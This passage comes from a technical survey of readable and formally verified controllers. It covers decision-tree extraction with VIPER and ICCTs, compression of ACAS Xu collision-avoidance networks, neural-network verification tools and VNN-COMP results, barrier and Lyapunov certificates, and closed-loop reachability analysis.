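The best program scored 55.5, compared with 41.0 for a controller of three simple rules that Siboni and colleagues wrote by hand. Only one search found this program, and the median search scored 30.4, worse than the handwritten rules, although some searches were very short. The best program also broke the limits on force or torque 13 times in 81 test cases, compared with four times for the handwritten rules. Siboni and colleagues say a better handwritten controller could narrow the gap in score.

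A metallurgist could recognise much of the program's logic, such as waiting longer between passes when the steel is too hot and slowing the rollers when the force is high. But a section labelled as a cautious option, which would split the remaining reduction into two passes, never runs because an earlier line always handles the same situation first. A reader who trusted the label would think the program was more careful than it is.

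Besides reading the programs, Siboni and colleagues checked 174 of them with Z3, a tool that can prove statements about a program for every allowed input. Z3 proved that none of them would roll the slab too thin, exceed the limit on a single reduction or command a negative reduction. The whole check took a median of 0.05 seconds per program. It did not cover the force and torque limits, so a program could pass and still break them.

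An early version of the checking software wrongly proved another property, that a thicker slab never leads to a smaller reduction, for 63 programs. These included the best program, which violates the property.

The best program also failed in a way that none of the checks covered. Siboni and colleagues tested it on 42 jobs outside the range used in the search, and it got stuck on five of them. In one, it had to roll a slab from 100 mm to 2 mm. It reached 5.400015 mm, which left 3.400015 mm to remove, but the mill allowed at most 3.4 mm in one pass. Because the remainder exceeded that limit, the program skipped its finishing step and commanded a reduction of 0.5 mm. The simulated mill ignores reductions below 1 mm, so the thickness didn't change and the program repeated the same command until the run ended.

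This failure is hard to spot in advance, even though every line of code involved is easy to read, because it depends on how the program interacts with the mill's minimum reduction and on a difference of 15 millionths of a millimetre. Testing on unfamiliar jobs exposed the problem, and the readable code then let Siboni and colleagues trace its cause. They propose adding a check that the program always removes at least 1 mm when that much remains and the mill allows it. They also suggest keeping several different programs and simulating each on a new job before choosing one. A set of four programs from the same search got stuck on only one of the 42 jobs, and a set from another group of searches completed them all.

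## Turning a neural controller into a decision tree

An engineer can train a neural network in the usual way, copy its behavior into a decision tree and discard the network, instead of searching for a readable program from scratch. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced an influential method for this, VIPER, in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). They wanted trees mainly because existing tools could prove properties of them, and only secondarily because trees are readable.

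### How VIPER copies a network

A tree fitted only to the network's runs has no examples of how to recover from the tree's own errors, which soon occur. If the tree gives the wrong command in 1% of states like those in its training data, the chance of 100 such steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, compared two ways of training a decision tree to imitate a neural network on a pole-balancing task with a top score of 1,000. A tree with 256 leaves, fitted to the network's own runs, averaged 155. A tree with 32 leaves averaged 777 when trained with DAgger, which also uses the states the tree itself reaches.

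VIPER adds a weighting step to DAgger:

1. Run the current controller in simulation and record the states it visits. The first round uses the network, and later rounds use the latest tree.
2. Look up the command the network would give in each of these states, and add the results to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Give each state a weight that reflects how costly a wrong command would be there.
4. Draw a sample from the data in proportion to the weights, and fit a new tree to it.
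5. Repeat, and keep the tree that performs best.

The weight of a state s is

weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

V(s) is the total reward the network would collect from state s onwards. Q(s, a) is the total if the controller first gives command a and the network then takes over. The weight is therefore the reward lost by giving the worst possible command. For example, the network might collect 100 points from either of two states. If the pole is nearly upright, the worst command still leaves 99 points, so the weight is 1. If the pole is about to fall, the worst command leaves 10, so the weight is 90.

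Bastani and colleagues use a corridor example to show why counting a copy's disagreements with the original policy is not enough to judge it. The best policy walks left to the end, then takes one different step to collect the largest reward. A copy that always walks left agrees with this policy almost everywhere but earns nothing, while one that always walks right disagrees at nearly every step but collects a reward almost as large at the other end.

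Weighting also made the trees smaller. On a version of Pong where the controller receives seven numbers instead of the screen image, VIPER needed 769 nodes (tests and leaves together) for a perfect score, while DAgger without the weights needed 7,967.

### What Bastani and colleagues proved

Each test in an ordinary tree compares one measurement with a threshold, so the states that lead to a given leaf form a box. The command is constant within that box. If the plant's equations are also linear within known regions, a safety question becomes a set of linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or", which tools such as Z3 can solve. A network of the kind described earlier is also piecewise linear, but each neuron can be on or off, so 32 neurons give about 4.3 billion combinations. Many of these can never occur, but a proof tool has to rule them out.

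Bastani and colleagues first tried to prove that a tree could play a toy version of Pong, with a wall in place of the opponent, and return any ball that started in the upper half of the screen with a speed within given limits. For a tree with 31 nodes, Z3 found a counterexample in which the ball starts near the edge and the paddle oscillates and misses. The network did not fail there, so copying it into a tree had introduced the fault. Adding one test at the top of the tree fixed the fault, and so did lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9. Z3 then proved that the repaired player never loses. Each check took less than five seconds.

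The repair was easy because changing the command in one box doesn't affect the rest of the controller, whereas retraining a network can cause new failures elsewhere. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, 2026) automated this kind of repair for controllers made of logic circuits, which also give one fixed command per box. If a controller might reach an unsafe state, their program searches for a safer command, several steps earlier if necessary, because a car one step from a collision may already be going too fast to stop. The program repaired controllers for three simulated tasks, including cruise control.

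Bastani and colleagues also produced two proofs for the cart-pole. The first showed that a tree copied from a network keeps the pole up while the cart moves to the right. The proof took 1.5 seconds, but it covers only the first ten steps and uses a linear approximation of the plant.

The second proof was of stability, which means that the cart and pole settle with the pole upright. The network and its tree both had perfect scores, but neither was stable, because the reward only required the pole not to fall. Bastani and colleagues therefore copied a different expert, an iterative version of the linear quadratic regulator. The resulting tree had one test and a linear rule at each of its two leaves.

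The stability proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the upright position, positive everywhere else, and always falling as the system moves. Near upright, every state leads to the same leaf, so the proof only has to cover one linear rule. The calculation took 3.9 seconds and showed that the controller recovers from any state in which all four variables are within 0.03 of zero, which for the pole means a lean of less than two degrees. The proof relies on a polynomial approximation of the cart-pole's equations. The tree was copied from a classical controller, so the result is not evidence that copying a network yields a stable tree.

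The speed comparisons from 2018 are now mainly of historical interest, because tools for networks have improved a great deal since then. For the full Pong game, Bastani and colleagues calculated how far a state could change before the command changed. This took under three seconds per state for the tree. For the network, Reluplex, a leading tool at the time, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and timed out after an hour on a fifth. Kohler and colleagues also object that the software for trees and for networks differs too much for such timings to be compared fairly.

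### What copying costs

Ringer and Tokic copied ten networks into trees with at most 1,024 leaves. The table shows the average return and the spread between runs for seven of them.

| Task | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | −101 ± 10 | −102 ± 11 |
| Acrobot | −84 ± 25 | −86 ± 44 |
| Swimmer | 355 ± 2 | 355 ± 2 |
| LunarLander | 149 ± 34 | 233 ± 58 |
| LunarLanderContinuous | 262 ± 64 | 236 ± 96 |
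| HalfCheetah | 8,898 ± 124 | 5,023 ± 356 |
| Walker2d | 3,917 ± 401 | 1,815 ± 1,061 |

Copying barely reduced the return on the first three tasks, but it reduced it by 44% on HalfCheetah and 54% on Walker2d. Ringer and Tokic suspect that 1,024 leaves were too few for these two robots. Each has 17 measurements, and splitting each one once, into high and low, would already take 2¹⁷ = 131,072 leaves. The robots also need six torques that vary smoothly, whereas a leaf can only hold fixed values, so the tree must approximate a smooth command in steps. MountainCar, by contrast, has only two measurements and three possible commands. The Swimmer also needs continuous torques, but the open-loop experiments showed that two fixed sine waves are enough to drive it.

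A larger tree can recover more of the performance. Bastani and colleagues copied a HalfCheetah network into a tree with 9,757 nodes, which kept 96% of the network's return (4,014 out of 4,189). But their network scored less than half as much as Ringer and Tokic's, so it may have been easier to copy. A tree with nearly 4,900 leaves is also hardly readable.

On LunarLander, the tree did much better than the network. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the network was overfitted and that the simpler copy generalised better, but they did not test this. The network was also weak, scoring below the 200 points that count as solving the task. Qian and colleagues copied other networks for the same task, and their trees kept 82% of one network's return and 55% of another's. The amount of return lost in copying therefore depends on the network as well as the task.

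### Pruning the tree

A tree with 1,024 leaves is too large to read in full, so Ringer and Tokic prune it. Their method assumes that branches the controller rarely uses matter less:

1. Run the tree and count how often it visits each node.
2. Remove a batch of the least-visited nodes, and merge neighbouring leaves that give the same command.
3. Run the smaller tree and measure its return.
4. Accept the change if the return is high enough. Otherwise, split the batch in half and try each half separately.
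5. Repeat until no further node can go.

The lowest acceptable return is

min( max(R − Δ, Φ), Γ )

where R is the return of the previous tree, Δ the largest loss allowed in one step, Φ an absolute minimum, and Γ the original return minus Δ. Suppose the original tree scored 500, with Δ = 10 and Φ = 450, so that Γ = 490. If the latest tree scored 480, the next one must score at least 470. Small losses can therefore add up, but the return can never fall below 450.

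This check is risky for safety-critical control because it uses the average return. If a branch catches the pole after a hard shove that happens once in 1,000 runs, the controller rarely uses it, so it is among the first branches removed. Deleting it lowers the average return by at most 0.1%, which would probably pass the check. VIPER's weights counteract this by favouring states where a mistake would greatly reduce the return, but only if those states occur in the training runs.

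One pruning run on LunarLanderContinuous, where the lander can vary its engine thrust smoothly, produced these results:

| Leaves | Return | Share of the network's return |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 ± 95.5 | 90% |
| 654 | 219.0 ± 125.5 | 83% |
| 126 | 163.5 ± 149.8 | 62% |
| 121 | 136.8 ± 157.8 | 52% |
| 116 | 137.9 ± 164.4 | 52% |
| 33 | 194.1 ± 119.0 | 74% |
| 32 | 206.4 ± 91.0 | 78% |
| 31 | 168.2 ± 157.2 | 64% |

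Performance fell as the tree shrank to about 120 leaves, then partly recovered as it shrank further. The tree with 32 leaves kept more of the return than trees nearly four times its size. Pruning may have removed harmful branches, but chance probably contributed too. The spreads are large, and the best of many noisy scores is likely to be too high. Kohler and colleagues addressed this by choosing their best policies and then retesting them on 100 new runs.

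Even if 206 is accurate, a spread of 91 means some landings went much worse than the average. The cart-pole tree, by contrast, has six leaves and lost no performance, and a person can read it in full. Bastani and colleagues needed only two leaves for a 200-step version of the task.

### Training a tree directly

Paleja and colleagues train a tree directly by reinforcement learning instead of copying a neural controller. They put a linear rule at each leaf and call the result an interpretable continuous control tree (ICCT).

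Decision trees are hard to train with most reinforcement learning methods, which adjust parameters by calculating how a small change would affect the result. A small change to the threshold in a yes-or-no test usually has no effect, but occasionally it switches the controller to a different branch. Earlier methods therefore trained a fuzzy tree, in which each test combines all the measurements and gives a probability for each branch, and converted it to yes-or-no tests only at the end. This conversion could ruin the controller, and on a lane-keeping task it cut the average return from 465 to −43,526.

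An ICCT uses yes-or-no tests throughout training and uses the fuzzy version only to calculate how to adjust the parameters. In one of Paleja and colleagues' examples, the two measurements are 2 and 3, their weights are 2 and 1, and the threshold is 1. The tree keeps only the measurement with the larger weight and calculates 2 × 2 − 1 = 3. The result is positive, so the tree takes the left branch. The fuzzy version gives that branch a probability of 0.95, which the training algorithm uses to calculate how to change the weight and threshold.

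Paleja and colleagues compared ICCTs of 2 to 32 leaves with trees trained by DAgger to copy a neural controller, and with networks of 67,000 to 83,000 parameters. In three of the tasks, the controller drives one car in simulated traffic to keep it flowing smoothly. The table gives average returns.

| Task | Copied tree | ICCT, fixed commands | ICCT, two inputs per rule | ICCT, all inputs | Large network |
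|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 777 | 984 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Lunar lander | 185 | 192 | 258 | 301 | 299 |
| Lane keeping | 395 | 374 | 459 | 477 | 478 |
| Single-lane ring | 122 | 121 | 122 | 121 | 122 |
| Multi-lane ring | 1,249 | 1,272 | 1,280 | 1,249 | 1,012 |
| Figure-8 road | 1,114 | 1,004 | 1,089 | 994 | 1,104 |

Direct training was not consistently better than copying. When both used fixed commands at the leaves, ICCTs beat the copied trees on three tasks and lost to them on three. Linear rules made more difference, closing the gap to the network on the first three tasks, where the best command varies smoothly with the state. SMoSE's linear rules also scored higher on HalfCheetah than Ringer and Tokic's tree with up to 1,024 fixed commands.

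In the multi-lane ring, the best ICCT scored about 3% higher than the best of three networks, which scored 1,240. Paleja and colleagues say that ICCTs outperform networks by up to 33%, but this figure overstates the advantage because it compares the best ICCT with the average of the three networks, one of which had only 221 parameters.

The lunar lander shows the cost of readability more clearly. With one input per rule, one of the tree's eight leaves applies when the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 and the angular velocity is above zero. Its commands are

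main engine = 2.1 × angle + 0.2

side engines = 9.8 × angle − 0.5

This version averaged 190 points, just short of the 200 needed to solve the task. Allowing a second input raised the score to 258, and allowing all eight raised it to 301.

The range of commands such a tree can give is also easy to calculate. If the angle stays between −0.1 and 0.1, the side-engine command from this leaf stays between −1.48 and 0.48. Checking the whole tree takes time proportional to the number of nodes times the number of measurements. This check bounds the controller's output but not the lander's motion.

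A small tree can still be unsafe. In a simulation of a Michigan motorway, a four-leaf ICCT with two inputs per rule made no unsafe lane changes in ten runs, but the version with one input per rule attempted 30. A network with 862 parameters also made none, while the largest network, with 71,426 parameters, had one collision and three unsafe lane changes. Ten runs are too few to say much about rare failures in any of these controllers.

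### Compressing a controller without losing its guarantee

A tree can also reproduce a controller exactly. *dtControl 2.0* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2021) starts from controllers that other software has calculated from a model of the plant, stored as tables of the permitted commands in every state. The program keeps dividing the states until all those in a leaf have the same permitted commands, so the tree keeps any safety guarantee the table had.

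The main example is a cruise controller that must never let its car hit the one in front and should keep the gap small. The table has 300,000 lines and takes up 418 megabytes. A standard tree needs 987 nodes. The program can shrink the tree to three nodes by keeping only some of the safe commands, but the car then slows to its minimum speed instead of keeping the gap small.

Tests based on the equations of motion produced a much better tree, which had 11 nodes and kept every safe command. Stopping distance depends on the square of the speed, so the boundary is curved, and ordinary tests can only approximate it in many small steps. The tree was clear enough for Ashok and colleagues to find a bug in the original model of the cars.

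However, someone has to supply the right equations, and some controllers are hard to compress. The tree for a truck-and-trailer controller still had 31,499 nodes. Tables are also impractical for robots like HalfCheetah, because even with only ten values for each of its 17 measurements, the table would have 10¹⁷ rows.

### Measuring readability with and without people

Kohler and colleagues looked for a trade-off between readability and performance across many tasks, measuring readability by computing time and file size instead of human judgement. They copied networks into 15 kinds of policy, including linear rules, trees and small networks. Of their roughly 40,000 policies, about 35,000 were for classic control tasks, 5,000 for simulated robots and 400 for Atari games.

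Every policy first had to be written out as plain code. Without this step, policies of the same type got nearly the same result whatever their size, because software libraries can do many calculations at once.

Whether a trade-off appeared depended on the task. On LunarLander, simpler policies performed just as well up to a point, and a small network offered the best compromise. On Pong, a tree did best, and only policies that were simple enough solved the game. No policy solved Seaquest, which has 180 measurements. The number of measurements was the best predictor of how readable a good policy would be. This is partly a result of the method, because a linear rule or network with more inputs needs more arithmetic.

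Whether using a tree involves a trade-off also depends on how much performance the task requires. Kohler and colleagues counted HalfCheetah as solved at 3,000 points. Ringer and Tokic's tree scored 5,023, so by that standard there is no trade-off, even though its network scored 8,898.

Tests with human readers, like the computing times, suggest that trees are easier to follow than networks. Paleja and colleagues asked 34 people to calculate driving commands using an ICCT, the same kind of tree written out as text, and a network. Participants were more accurate with the tree than with the network. They were faster with both the tree and the text than with the network, and rated both as more interpretable. The tree and the text did not differ significantly, and practice did not improve the results.

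Both approaches measure the effort of working out a single command, not whether a person can find a dangerous rule or predict what the car will do over the next ten seconds. Computing time also doesn't reflect what the measurements mean, so a test on "feature 13" counts the same as a test on the pole's angle.

The tree that people read may not be the one that was scored. In Qian and colleagues' study, the 50 participants worked from a Ms. Pac-Man tree cut to three levels, but the returns came from the full tree. Qian and colleagues do not report how well the shortened tree plays.

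## Aircraft collision avoidance: proving properties of a network nobody can read

Proof tools can work on controllers that people cannot read, and researchers have tested this most often on ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system tracks another aircraft, the intruder, and once a second gives its own aircraft one of five advisories: "clear of conflict" (carry on), a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second.

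### From a table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu started as a table in which its designers had scored each advisory for each situation in advance, allowing for the risk of collision and the nuisance of needless alerts. In flight, the system looks up the nearest situation in the table and picks the advisory with the best score. Seven numbers describe a situation: the distance and direction to the intruder, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

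*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) explains that the table was too large for the intended aircraft computers. The original took up hundreds of gigabytes. Removing situations where the scores varied smoothly reduced it to just over 2 gigabytes, with five scores for each of the 120 million remaining situations. Older certified hardware could probably hold 120 megabytes, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive.

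Julian and colleagues tried decision trees, but even trees of up to 100 megabytes disagreed with the table in more than 6% of situations. A network with about 600,000 parameters needed only 2.4 megabytes and disagreed in 2%. However, evaluating it took 50 times as long as a table lookup, and the system may have to handle 30 intruders within a second. They therefore trained 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine vertical separation times and five previous advisories. Only one network runs in a given situation, with the other five measurements as its inputs, which made evaluation slightly faster than the lookup.

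The version that verification researchers use has six hidden layers of 50 neurons each. The first hidden layer has 300 parameters, the next five have 2,550 each and the output layer has 255, which makes 13,305 per network and about 600,000 across all the networks.

Compression changed some of the advice. The two best scores in a situation are often close, so a small error can swap them. A large network trained only to reproduce the scores kept the table's turn advisories in 72–74% of cases. Penalising errors that could change the advice raised this to 90–94%. Julian and colleagues then simulated 10 million encounters with the small networks:

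| Controller | Near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters | Encounters with an alert | Encounters with a reversed turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 1.472 | 67.1% | 2.7% |
| First small networks | 1.846 | 56.7% | 4.8% |
| Final small networks | 1.451 | 65.1% | 3.1% |

The first small networks had 25% more near collisions than the table. One cause was a penalty that made the table's scores jump abruptly, because networks of this size reproduce such jumps badly. Julian and colleagues moved the penalty out of the networks and calculated it separately. They also included some of the system's in-flight adjustments to the scores in the training. The final networks did as well as the table. They had about 21 fewer near collisions in 10 million encounters, a difference that could be chance.

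*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) later compared five of the 45 standard networks with the tables and found much larger differences in the advice. The networks agreed with the tables in 92–99% of situations where the table advised "clear of conflict", but in only 57–70% of those where it advised a turn, which is when the advice matters most. Some of the disagreement may come from a difference in versions, because these tables are larger than the one Julian and colleagues compressed.

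Boniol and colleagues also compressed the tables without changing any advice. They used decision diagrams, which resemble decision trees except that identical branches merge. Each 944-megabyte table shrank to between 1.8 and 2.8 megabytes, and the diagram they timed ran 25 to 70 times faster than the networks on four small embedded computers. However, the diagrams leave out the scores, which the system needs when it faces several intruders at once. Their code runs to about 1.5 million lines, so they are no more readable than the networks. For a single intruder, though, ACAS Xu can fit into a small memory without a neural network.

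### A property as inequalities

One of the properties that Boniol and colleagues checked says that if the intruder is behind and no faster, the advice must be "clear of conflict". Let ρ be the distance in feet, θ the direction of the intruder and ψ its relative heading, both in radians, and v_own and v_int the two speeds. The property covers every situation in which

v_int ≤ v_own

8,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 62,000

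−3.1416 ≤ θ ≤ −3.1316

−0.06 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.06

In the standard networks the lowest score wins, so the output must satisfy

score(clear) < score(each of the four turns)

This property rules out a false alarm. A property that rules out a missed alarm would cover inputs where the intruder is close ahead and require at least one turn to have a lower score than "clear of conflict".

A verifier tries to find a counterexample, an input that meets the conditions but gives a forbidden output, or to prove that none exists.

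### Bounding, relaxing and splitting

Most current verifiers repeat the same few steps:

1. Work out the lowest and highest value each neuron can take, layer by layer, for the allowed inputs.
2. Replace the bend in each neuron's output with straight-line limits, which are easier to calculate with.
3. Use these limits to bound the network's output. If the bound satisfies the property, stop.
4. Otherwise, split the problem into two smaller cases and repeat the process for each.

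The bend comes from the function max(0, z), called ReLU, which each neuron applies to its weighted sum z. A network with two such neurons is small enough to verify by hand. Its input x lies between −1 and 1, and

a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, 2x − 1)

y = a − b

Suppose the output y is a command that must never exceed 0.6. The first neuron's output a lies between 0 and 1. The sum 2x − 1 lies between −3 and 1, so b also lies between 0 and 1. These ranges show only that y is at most 1 − 0 = 1, which is too high to prove the property. This bound is loose because a = 1 requires x = 1, while b = 0 requires x to be at most 0.5.

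Straight-line limits keep track of x. If z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, then max(0, z) is at least 0, at least z, and at most u(z − l)/(u − l), the line joining the two ends of its graph. For the first neuron, this gives a ≤ (x + 1)/2. For the second, b ≥ 0 and b ≥ 2x − 1. Together they give two limits on the output:

y ≤ (x + 1)/2

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − (2x − 1) = 1.5 − 1.5x

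The first limit rises with x and the second falls. They cross at x = 0.5, where both equal 0.75, so y cannot exceed 0.75. This bound is better than 1 but still not enough.

The next step is to split on the first neuron. If x ≤ 0, then a = 0 and y is at most 0. If x ≥ 0, then a = x, so y ≤ x and y ≤ x − (2x − 1) = 1 − x. These limits cross at x = 0.5, so y is at most 0.5. In both cases y is below 0.6, which proves the property.

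This procedure, called branch-and-bound, saves work because the verifier splits only the cases that its bounds cannot settle. A verifier can also split the inputs instead of the neurons. Halving the range of each ACAS Xu input gives 32 smaller regions, which is manageable, but doing the same for an image with 150,000 values would give far too many regions to check.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) introduced the first practical method for verifying networks of this size. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard way to solve linear inequalities. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, the method temporarily allows a neuron's output not to match its input, repairs the mismatches as it goes, and splits a neuron into two cases only when necessary. Later tools are faster because they calculate bounds for many cases at once on graphics cards. Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023)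 report in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* that every team in the first contest, in 2020, used ordinary processors, but by 2022 the top three all used graphics cards and branch-and-bound.

### Why the problem is hard in principle

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. A counterexample is quick to check by running the network on it, but finding one is at least as hard as any other problem whose solutions are quick to check. No known method solves all such problems quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

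The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of conditions such as "p or q or not r", and the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy them all. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. One neuron can test the condition above by computing

max(0, r − p − q)

This is 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds, so the sum of all these neurons is 0 only when every condition holds.

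The network must also reject inputs such as 0.5, which are neither true nor false. The two-neuron example does this, since for x between 0 and 1 its output is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. The combined network can therefore output zero if and only if the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was always fast would solve every such puzzle quickly.

The result concerns the worst case as networks grow, so a particular network of 300 neurons may not be hard to verify. Even networks built from these puzzles can be practical to verify. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that four tools solved all 100 random puzzles of up to 100 variables. Decision trees avoid the problem for questions about a single command, because each leaf is a single case.

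### What the tools can prove today

VNN-COMP is a yearly contest in which the organisers run every team's verifier on cloud computers of equal cost. Its ACAS Xu benchmark has 186 instances: four properties for each of the 45 networks, and six more properties for one network each. When researchers first tried these checks, some took days and others never finished. In 2026, each tool had 116 seconds per instance.

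| Tool | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Solved, of 186 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| vibecheck | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| PyRAT | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| CORA | 137 | 47 | 184 |
| SuperSimple | 54 | 38 | 92 |

The top three tools usually needed less than five seconds per instance. Among the slower instances, one took vibecheck 18 seconds and another took PyRAT 25. An instance also counts as solved when a tool shows that the network breaks the property, which happened in a quarter of the instances.

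SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that shows what simple methods can do. It searches for a counterexample, then calculates bounds with straight-line limits, but it never splits. It found most of the counterexamples and well under half of the proofs. α,β-CROWN uses the same kind of bounds, so splitting probably accounts for much of the difference between the two tools.

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built vibecheck in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, an AI coding tool that wrote most of the code. Overall, vibecheck came second with 2,278.6 points to the winner's 2,344.0. It had no incorrect results in the main track, whereas NeuralSAT, an established tool, had 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

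A false proof from a verifier could lead engineers to trust a dangerous controller. The contest exposes a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample or the organisers already know the answer. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, report that a rival team found that Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, could wrongly claim that no counterexample existed for one set of image networks. The organisers eventually want each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

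The 2026 contest also had two new kinds of ACAS Xu property, which compare two runs of a network or two different networks. Monotonicity requires an output to move in only one direction as an input increases. Four tools found counterexamples to all 50 monotonicity instances. These failures may not be defects, because good collision advice need not be monotonic. As an intruder's position shifts from left to right, the best advice may change from a right turn to a left turn. Ladner and colleagues do not say which inputs and outputs the instances involved.

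Equivalence requires two networks to behave alike. α,β-CROWN solved all 50 equivalence instances, proving 46 and refuting four, while PyRAT solved 40 and vibecheck 38. An equivalence proof could be useful to anyone who compresses a controller, because it covers every input in a region.

### What the proofs leave out

The ten standard properties together do not guarantee safe flight, because each covers a limited set of situations. Boniol and colleagues added a property about a slower intruder behind the aircraft, but it covers less than 0.2% of the directions in which an intruder could lie.

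Some of the standard properties may also be wrong. Boniol and colleagues found that four of the ten fail on at least one of the original tables. The benchmark applies two of these four to only one network each, so they may fail only in situations they were not meant to cover. The other two apply to all 45 networks, yet each fails on three of the five tables. Either the tables sometimes give bad advice or the properties misdescribe good advice. A verifier cannot determine which, and Boniol and colleagues leave the question open.

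Another gap arises because many verifiers model exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds its results at each step. If two advisories have almost the same score, rounding could change which one wins, even if a proof rules this out. The 2026 contest therefore accepts a counterexample as refuting a proof only if the network breaks the property, with no tolerance, when run on a standard program. If the output falls short of a violation by up to 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample keeps its points, but the other tool's proof stands. This makes the scoring consistent, but the standard program also rounds, so its result does not establish what would happen on an aircraft's computer.

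The largest gap is that the properties leave out the aircraft's motion. Each property concerns the advice at one moment, but a collision depends on a series of advisories, how the aircraft responds to them, and what the intruder does. Julian and colleagues' simulations include these effects but cover only a sample of encounters. They also show that even the original table does not prevent every near collision, so a proof that none can occur would have to exclude some encounters. Proving safety over time requires computing the reachable set of the closed loop, which entrants in a separate contest do for a related system, VerticalCAS.

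### Certificates that include the motion

A certificate is another way to cover motion. It is a function of the plant's state that reduces a question about the whole future to a question about one step. A barrier certificate B shows that the plant never enters an unsafe state. If f(x) is the state that follows x under the controller, two conditions must hold:

1. Every state x with B(x) ≤ 0 is safe.
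2. If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(f(x)) ≤ 0.

A plant that starts with B at or below zero then stays safe forever. For example, suppose an oven must stay below 400°F. Its controller heats only below 380°F, raising the temperature by at most 5°F per step, and at 380°F or above the oven cools. The certificate B = temperature − 390 works because an oven below 380°F will still be below 385°F after the next step, and an oven between 380°F and 390°F will cool.

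For more complicated plants, researchers train a small network to act as the certificate. They can also train one to act as a Lyapunov function, whose value must fall at every step until the plant settles, as in the stability proof for the cart-pole tree. They then combine the certificate, controller and plant model into one network so that an ordinary verifier can check the certificate's conditions.

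VNN-COMP includes both kinds. Its cersyve benchmark has safety certificates for simple control tasks, and LSNC-ReLU has a Lyapunov function for a simulated drone that flies in a vertical plane. These networks are tiny compared with those for images, but they are not always easier to verify:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Tools that proved at least one property |
|---|---|---|---|
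| VGGNet-16 (images) | 138 million | 18 of 18 | 4 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 | 7 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 | 13 |
| cersyve (safety certificates) | 1,000–4,000 | 12 of 12 | 7 |
| LSNC-ReLU (drone stability) | 275 | 80 of 80 | 2 |

Only two tools proved any properties of the drone's 275-parameter network, although four proved properties of an image network 500,000 times its size. The number of tools is only a rough guide to difficulty, because some teams did not enter every benchmark. But PyRAT and NNV did enter the drone benchmark and found only counterexamples.

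The likely reason is that the properties being proved differ. An image property usually covers small changes to one picture, sometimes to a single pixel, so most neurons stay on one side of the bend in their activation function and don't need to be split into cases. A certificate has to hold throughout a large region of states, and the Lyapunov function must decrease everywhere in that region, including where it decreases only slightly. A small controller makes a proof easier, but the size of the region and the margin for error can matter more.

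A certificate also depends on the model of the plant. In the drone benchmark, the model is a small network trained to approximate the drone's equations of motion. The proof covers that approximation, so applying it to a real drone would require a limit on how far the drone's behavior can differ from the network's.

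## Small networks in the loop: the 2026 closed-loop verification contest

A certificate covers the whole future at once, but someone has to find one. The more direct method is to follow the closed loop step by step from a set of starting states and check that it never meets an unsafe one. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021) defines the reachable sets by

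R₀ = the starting set

Rₜ₊₁ = f(Rₜ)

where f takes every state in the set to the state that follows it under the controller. Tools can rarely calculate these sets exactly, so they calculate larger sets that enclose them. If the enclosure avoids every unsafe state, so does the plant. If the enclosure touches an unsafe state, the question stays open, because the plant itself might never go there.

### How the error grows

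To check a network alone, a tool encloses its outputs once. In a loop, the tool passes the enclosure of the commands through the plant model and feeds the resulting enclosure of the states back into the network at the next step, so any looseness carries over into the next input.

In an invented example, the plant has one state, x, and its next state is x + u, where u is the network's command. The network computes u = −0.5x, so x halves at each step. If x starts between −1 and 1, a crude tool that records only ranges finds that u lies between −0.5 and 0.5, adds the two ranges, and concludes that the next state lies between −1.5 and 1.5. The upper bound of 1.5 assumes that x = 1 and u = 0.5 occur together, which is impossible because the network outputs −0.5 when x = 1.

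A better tool records how u depends on x. Suppose it finds that u is within 0.1 of −0.5x, where the 0.1 comes from its straight-line limits on the neurons. Each new range is then half the previous one plus 0.1.

| Step | True range of x | Ranges only | Tracking the dependence on x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | ±1 | ±1 | ±1 |
| 1 | ±0.5 | ±1.5 | ±0.6 |
| 2 | ±0.25 | ±2.25 | ±0.4 |
| 3 | ±0.125 | ±3.375 | ±0.3 |

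After three steps, the crude enclosure is 27 times as wide as the true range, and it keeps growing while the true range shrinks. The better enclosure levels off at ±0.2 because each step halves the existing error and adds new error. If each step instead doubled the existing error, as happens for a while when a pole falls, an error of 0.1 would exceed 100 after ten steps.

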